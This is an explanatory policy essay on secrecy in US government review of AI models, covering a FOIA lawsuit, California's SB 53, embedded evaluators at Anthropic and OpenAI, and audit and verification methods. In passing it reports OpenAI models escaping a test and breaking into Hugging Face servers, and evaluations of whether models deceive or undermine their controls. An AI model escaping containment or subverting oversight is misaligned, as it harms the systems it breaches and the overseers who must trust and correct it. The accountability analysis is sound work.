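| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could get a covered model early | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects properly classified information. The government wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August that the framework was unclassified. The remark may have been careless, only part of the document may be classified, or officials may have classified it later. Executive Order 13526 allows them to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only one document at a time and under the direction of the agency's head, deputy head or another designated senior official. The phrase "grave damage" is also odd, because it doesn't match any of the order's three levels. If the framework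 was already classified when officials discussed it with the companies, everyone who read it needed a clearance.

Exemption 3 covers information that another law keeps secret. The government cited a 2015 law that protects cyber threat indicators and defensive measures that companies share with it. A list of trusted partners doesn't obviously fit either description, and neither does a procedure for reviewing models.

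The government has a better argument under Exemption 4, which protects confidential business information. It says it derived the names of the trusted partners from customer lists that AI companies submitted in confidence. A list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model might also show thieves where to look for it. But officials could still publish the number of partners, their industries and the criteria for choosing them.

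Exemption 5 covers legal advice, internal deliberation and communications with the president. The deliberative privilege does not normally protect a finished policy that officials are applying. The presidential communications privilege can protect such a policy, including the entire document, which may be why the government says it cannot release a single sentence. But in 2013 a federal judge ordered the release of a presidential directive on global development, partly because officials had circulated it far beyond the president's close advisers. Officials have shown the AI framework even to people outside the government.

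Without that privilege, the claim that no part of the framework can be separated and released is hard to believe. The published executive order already describes the 30 days of early access and the selection of trusted partners, so a sentence in the framework that repeats either point would contain no secret.

The government's only record of the framework's legal authority is a draft of the order the president later signed. It is normal to keep lawyers' advice on a draft private. But if a statute authorises the framework, an official could name the statute without releasing any advice. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions as of early November.

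The suit has nonetheless revealed that the framework has a title, a date and seven pages, and that officials were still sending companies lists of approved partners in mid-September. These disclosures do not appear to have harmed national security.

Protect Democracy contrasted the government's silence with the response to a serious accident. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day. A detailed account of how AI agents broke into a real company is at least as sensitive as a timetable for reviewing models, although the comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had no foreign informants to protect.

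### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy accepts that governments may review powerful models before release. She proposes five questions that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer about the framework.

1. What makes a model "covered"? Officials could publish the kinds of ability that matter, the standard of evidence and the steps the NSA's director takes. This would do little harm if the test questions stayed secret.
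2. How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? A time limit reveals nothing about a threat. De Mooy also wants release to be the default when the time expires, unless officials invoke a legal power and state their basis. Someone could fairly object to releasing a dangerous model because the testers were slow, but officials could decide that in public.
3. Who gets early access, and by what criteria? The criteria are safe to publish. The names are more difficult, for the reasons the government gave under Exemption 4.
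4. What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong? The route for an appeal can be public. The developer also needs the reasons, and these may contain real secrets, such as a report from an informant in a foreign army. De Mooy would allow narrow redactions.
5. What will the public learn, and when? She asks for yearly statistics on the number of reviews, their length and their results, and for prompt notice of any restriction. With so few leading developers, readers might guess which company a statistic described. That could embarrass the company but would rarely expose a source.

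The fifth answer needs one exception. Officials could delay the notice while a model with an unrepaired flaw is still available, provided they set a deadline for publication.

De Mooy also wants consequences if the government stops reporting. The reviewers would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and repeated failures would send the arrangement back to Congress for renewal. Without such a rule, officials could quietly stop publishing the statistics, as they did with the testing centre's reports and as the Pentagon did when it removed its weapons-testing reports from public view.

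### How California's SB 53 handles redactions

California has already written a rule for publishing a document that contains secrets. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. The law's rule on redactions has three parts:

- A developer may remove what it must in order to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law.
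- The published version must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for the secrecy allows.
- The developer must keep the removed text for five years.

Suppose a company tests whether a model can help someone make a virus more contagious. It could remove the laboratory steps from its report and write, "We removed two paragraphs that describe how the model solved a problem in virus production, because they could help someone cause an outbreak." A reader would learn what kind of danger the company found and roughly how much it left out. The original text should still exist if the state's attorney general later suspects that the company hid a bad result.

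The rule is better than an unexplained gap, but the company makes the first judgement about what to remove, and nobody has to check it. A company can also use the words "as far as the reason allows" as an excuse. If it relied on a classified briefing, federal law might stop it from saying even which kind of threat it had heard about. The law also wouldn't usually require a company to explain why it withdrew a feature after a secret warning, because the required reports cover catastrophic risks and new models.

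The law discourages some abuses by barring developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The largest developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer therefore takes a risk if it uses a redaction to hide a failed test while claiming in the rest of the report that all went well.

Under SB 53, developers report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office can keep individual reports confidential, but it must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027.

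The federal government could apply the redaction rule to its seven-page framework by publishing the pages with black bars and a reason beside each bar. The Vaughn index gives reasons for withholding the document as a whole, so readers can't tell whether the secret is on every page or in one line.

### Two warnings about encryption

In late 2026 the public received two warnings about cryptography within days of each other, one with the evidence and one without.

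On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, presenting results that an internal Claude model had found. Lattice cryptography is designed to resist quantum computers and relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Three of the papers supported the security of some lattice systems, and the fourth described a new attack. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reported that the computer program Lean had checked the proofs, so readers did not have to trust Anthropic about the mathematics.

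Lean could not show whether the attack mattered in practice. Within days, a panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, addressed that question in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The panel found that the attack did not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards based on lattices. Although it expected the attack to improve, it advised organisations to keep moving to encryption that resists quantum computers. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, said it remained confident in both standards. NIST had an interest in defending its own work, but the panel had reached the same conclusion, and any cryptographer who disagreed could point to the step they disputed in the papers.

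That same week, US officials urged organisations to change their encryption faster because of other discoveries about cryptography already in use, but did not publish those discoveries. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discoveries were separate from Anthropic's work, and that US officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

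Outsiders could conclude that two allied governments took the problem seriously, although both may have relied on the same evidence. The officials' phrase ruled out an immediate, widespread threat, but not a slow one or one aimed at a few targets. Since the remedy was to adopt newer encryption, the weakness was probably in the older systems. Outsiders could not tell which systems, whether an attacker would need a quantum computer, or how sure the officials were.

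The case for secrecy is unusually strong here. Large organisations take years to replace their encryption. Even after they do, an attacker who had recorded old messages could use a published method to read them. Naming the weak system might also help attackers, because it would reveal that an attack exists and where a mathematician or an AI model could search for it.

Past advice from the NSA gives reasons both to trust such a warning and to doubt it. In the 1970s the agency helped change the design of the DES encryption standard without explaining why, and many people suspected a trick. Around 1990, researchers discovered that the changes had protected DES against an attack that wasn't publicly known when they were made. But documents leaked in 2013 indicated that the NSA had promoted a different standard, Dual EC, because it contained a weakness the agency could exploit.

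Officials could have reduced the doubt, with little risk to secrecy, by saying whether independent cryptographers with clearances had checked the discoveries and whether any disagreed. They could also have set a date for reviewing what to publish.

A hospital deciding whether to replace its encryption early had public evidence that the new system was sound, but only the officials' word that the old one was becoming unsafe. It could still reasonably follow the advice, because it would have to make the change eventually and acting early mainly meant spending the money sooner. Following a secret warning to withdraw an AI model requires much more trust, because the company's customers lose the model at once and may never learn whether the danger was real.

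## Confidential testing inside AI companies, and proofs that reveal little

When a company withdraws an AI model after a secret warning, its customers can't read its records or question its engineers. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a few outsiders do both. Until then, most outside assessments had relied on public information and products anyone could use, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The new evaluators see much more, but the companies can remove evidence from the evaluators' reports.

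### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) reported that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, the non-profit that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic said it wanted to be accountable for its safety decisions but could not publish everything behind them, because some details would help attackers or were commercially sensitive. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto what they publish.

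OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the resulting programme much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
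|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, records and staff |
| Scope | METR's assessments of risk at the company | An agreed topic for each assessor |
| Redaction | Any non-public information, but METR may disclose that Anthropic used this right and whether it affected important findings | Confidential information, but Apollo and Transluce may explain how this affected their conclusions |
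| Delay | METR's first two reports came out three weeks after the announcement | OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish |
| Veto | None | None over a whole report, but Transluce may not publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

In September, Constantin (2026) had reported the principle about delay in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The principle is reasonable when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use, but much less so when the report only describes a bad decision by the company.

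Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one assessor's conditions in unusual detail. Transluce's staff have six weeks to study how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar faults. They can request more access, which OpenAI may refuse, and Transluce will publish the requests and refusals. Readers can then judge whether a reassuring report rests on the relevant evidence. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends.

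The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit for anyone interested in secret threat information, because companies often make their most important decisions before they release a model. If Transluce found that OpenAI was holding back a model for a poor reason, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public. The committee will receive Transluce's findings without redactions and can delay a release, so the finding might still have consequences.

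A six-person team from Apollo Research has four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Apollo may soon need that right, because OpenAI's restrictions on its access could prevent it from reaching a definite answer, according to EconoTimes' December article *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

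Goodfire's researchers will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own staff, and will publish some of what they learn. This is less like an audit, and in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared it to contract work. He praised OpenAI's choice of all four groups but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise.

### A conclusion without most of its evidence

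METR's first reports from Anthropic show what such access can achieve. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. METR read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explained that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below twofold. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed twofold. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast.

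The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it gave readers little idea of how close that estimate was to two. METR could correct that impression because it had read both versions and was free to publish the difference. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models at the time posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

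Readers could not check most of the reasoning, however. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) had reported that Anthropic could redact certain sensitive findings. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could speed up other AI developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

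That warning makes the redactions a more serious problem. Because the evidence did not point clearly one way, readers had to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own views and tell good evaluators from lenient ones. She worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and thought a careful reader of that report could interpret the incident about as well as she could, which was not possible for readers of the November report.

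Still, METR had more freedom to describe what was missing than many government reviewers do, and that freedom went beyond a company's permission to publish selected facts. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier exercise in which METR wrote private reports for several AI companies, and each company approved the non-public information that could appear in the public report.

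### Classified material

The published conditions deal with company secrets. Transluce's, for example, let OpenAI ask for the removal of "intellectual property and other non-public information", but do not mention classified information. METR (2026) says it sorts information into six confidentiality levels and tells only the researchers directly involved about an unreleased model, which they discuss under a codename. This resembles the government's need-to-know rule, but a METR confidentiality level is not a security clearance.

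Neither company could give evaluators classified information by contract, because the government controls access to it. Most of the companies' own employees would not qualify for that access, so "employee-like" access does not include classified briefings.

If Anthropic withdrew a model after a briefing, an evaluator without a clearance might still see what the company's logs showed, whether its engineers objected, and whether weaker models could do what the withdrawn model could. She could publish that her conclusion depended on intelligence she had not seen. But if officials had forbidden the company to mention the briefing, she might not know that any intelligence was missing.

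### Four levels of assurance

Readers need a way to tell a quick test from a thorough investigation. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much an auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best existing practice, and the proposed minimum for advanced AI |
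| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more access to private information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Risks across the company, with still fewer untested assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

OpenAI's pilots look like AAL-1. METR's first assessment there covers one very large training run, within which METR can set its own priorities. Transluce will look at selected tests. METR's work at Anthropic is closer to AAL-2, because its staff can move around the company's systems and compare public statements with private ones. But its November reports dealt mainly with one question, so they were not a company-wide risk audit.

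No current arrangement comes near AAL-4. An evaluator with an employee's access can still miss a document that the company keeps from most employees. The proposal's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would benefit if companies bought more audits. That is a reason to scrutinise the recommendation for more audits, but the scale could just as easily embarrass those organisations by showing how little a particular audit established.

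Brundage and colleagues also recommend that audits expire when the facts behind them change. They would combine occasional deep investigations with automatic monitoring and new reviews after major releases or incidents.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a lot by talking to employees, so they need employees to know what they are allowed to say. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact while it investigated how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Wang was a programme manager.

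OpenAI said an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quoted the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that there had been a pattern of misconduct, but did not publish the details or link the dismissals to METR.

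The three gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Wang said the company's reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with people at other companies.

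Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something he shouldn't, and a company can use a real breach as an excuse to remove someone inconvenient. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish personnel files, but without the policy, the messages or an independent finding, outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth.

The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending or narrowing its work with METR. OpenAI did not end that work, and METR was among the four assessors it announced in November, but the new rules on conversations with staff are strict. Apollo cannot publish information from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. This rule protects OpenAI from one employee's misunderstanding,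 but it also lets OpenAI decide whether an inconvenient remark counts as evidence.

A written list of what staff may tell an evaluator would have helped both sides in October, as would a log of what staff had shared. An outside lawyer could have compared the two. Whistleblowing laws protect some employees who report dangers or lawbreaking, but they offer less certain protection to those who only answer an evaluator's questions.

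### Fixing the evidence in advance

Evaluators also need to know that nobody has rewritten a record since the decision. A cryptographic commitment can show this while keeping the record secret. Suppose an official telephones an AI company with a warning on 12 June:

1. An employee writes a note of the call straight away and adds a long random number to the end.
2. She runs the note through a hash function, a public formula that turns a text of any length into a short code, often 64 characters long. Changing a single comma gives a completely different code.
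3. The company publishes the code and keeps the note and the random number.
4. A year later, it shows both to an auditor. She runs them through the same formula and compares the result with the published code.

If the codes match, the company has almost certainly not changed the note. The random number stops people from working out the contents by trial and error. Without it, someone who suspected that the note named only the attackers' country could try "the attackers are from Iran", then the same sentence with other countries, until the code matched.

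If Anthropic and the government had both done this on 12 June 2026, an inspector general could later have compared two accounts that neither side could have changed since, but would still have had to decide which to believe. A company could also publish codes for two contradictory notes and later show only the more flattering one, so the auditor should insist on seeing the note behind every code. If a note contained classified information, the company would need to store it on an approved system and would probably want the agency's permission before publishing even the code.

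### A secret test and a secret model

A different problem arises when the government won't show a company its test and the company won't hand over its model. The traditional solution is for both sides to bring their material to a secure building with an isolated network, run the test there, and release only the result.

A secure enclave does something similar inside a computer chip. It keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. A test could go like this:

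1. The agency and the company agree on a program that will run the test and release only a score.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the chip signs a code that identifies exactly what it has loaded.
3. Each side checks this code before sending its material in encrypted form, the agency its questions and the company its model.
4. The program gives the questions to the model, marks the answers and sends out the score.
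5. The enclave erases everything else.

In 2018 researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract secrets from Intel's enclaves, and others have since found more weaknesses. An intelligence agency might therefore prefer to use a locked building for its most sensitive questions.

Scores can leak information too. If a company can take the test as often as it likes, it can keep the changes that improve its score and so tune the model to questions it has never seen. The agency could prevent this by limiting the number of attempts. The company should also commit to its model file before the test, so an auditor can check that the tested model is the one it sells. The Huawei evaluation centre struggled for years to make the equivalent check on telephone equipment.

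This would suit the classified hacking test in Executive Order 14409. For instance, it could show that a model scored 71 when the threshold was 70, but not whether the threshold was sensible or the questions were good.

### Proving that two warheads match

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston worked out how to do this with a nuclear warhead. Under a disarmament treaty, an inspector needs to know that the object a country is about to dismantle is a real warhead, but the country will not let her see how it is built.

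An example with marbles illustrates their idea. Alice has two cups and wants to prove to Bob that both hold the same number of marbles, without revealing the number. Each cup holds 30, so she secretly puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets to bring each total to 100. Bob chooses which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each. Alice would have made the totals 100 whatever number the cups held, so Bob learns only that the cups match.

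If Alice cheats with cups of 30 and 40, she can prepare buckets of 70 and 60 and hope that Bob pairs them so that both totals come to 100. He has an even chance of pairing them the other way and finding 90 and 110. If they repeat the game five times, the probability that she goes undetected is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%.

The warhead scheme uses neutrons in place of marbles:

1. The inspector picks one warhead as a reference, perhaps from a missile she has chosen at random, because a country is unlikely to keep fakes on its working missiles.
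2. The country secretly preloads sets of detectors with the "negative" of the pattern that neutrons should make after passing through a real warhead.
3. The inspector chooses which set to use for the reference warhead and which for the object she is checking.
4. A machine fires neutrons through each object into its detectors, which add the new counts to the preloaded ones.
5. If the objects match, every detector shows the same total, apart from random variation. The picture is blank.

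Suppose a real warhead lets 300 of every 1,000 neutrons through to a particular detector. The country preloads the detector with 700, so a real warhead brings the total to about 1,000. A fake that let 450 through would bring it to about 1,150. The detectors use droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so the inspector does not have to trust electronics that the country might have tampered with. Glaser and Goldston's group later tested the principle on arrangements of metal cubes.

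The method proves that two objects match, so it depends on the reference warhead being real. An AI company could use a mathematical version of it to prove that the model it had committed to got a certain score, without revealing the model. For large models, producing such a proof usually takes far more computing than running the test. Nobody has a way to express "our informant was telling the truth" as a statement that such a proof could establish.

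### Checking 60 reasons out of 200

An auditor can learn a lot about a secret list without reading all of it. In a hypothetical case, an AI company has 200 secret reasons for blocking requests, each based on a particular piece of threat intelligence. It publishes a separate commitment for each reason. An auditor with a security clearance then draws 60 of the reasons at random and leaves the other 140 unread. Because she draws them after the commitments are published, the company cannot alter the ones she will see. She checks that each reason she draws matches its commitment and is supported by the intelligence the company received.

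Suppose 10 of the 200 reasons have no support. On average she would draw 3 of them, since 60 is 30% of 200. To find the chance that she misses all 10, take the unsupported reasons one at a time. The first is among the 140 she did not draw with probability 140/200. If it is, 139 of the remaining 199 places are also outside her sample, so the probability for the second is 139/199. The same step for all ten gives:

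140/200 × 139/199 × 138/198 × … × 131/191 ≈ 0.026

She therefore has about a 97.4% chance of drawing at least one of the 10. Her chance is much lower if there are only a few to find.

| Unsupported reasons among the 200 | Chance that a sample of 60 misses them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 2.6% |
| 20 | 0.05% |

If all 60 reasons have support, she can be fairly confident that no more than eight of the 200 lack it. If nine or more lacked support, the chance of finding support for all 60 would be less than 4%. She could publish this result without describing any of the threats.

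The calculation assumes that she recognises any unsupported reason she draws, and that the list is complete. If the company also blocks requests based on a 201st reason that it never committed to, she cannot draw that reason. She could look for missing reasons by picking blocked requests from the company's logs and asking which reason applied to each. Neither check would find dangerous requests that the company should block but doesn't. Tests of Anthropic's nuclear classifier have the same weakness.

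The auditor also cannot tell whether the intelligence was true by opening a larger sample. She compares each reason with the report behind it, so she can catch a company that exaggerated what officials told it. But if all 200 reasons rely on one informant who lied, she could open every one and find nothing wrong.
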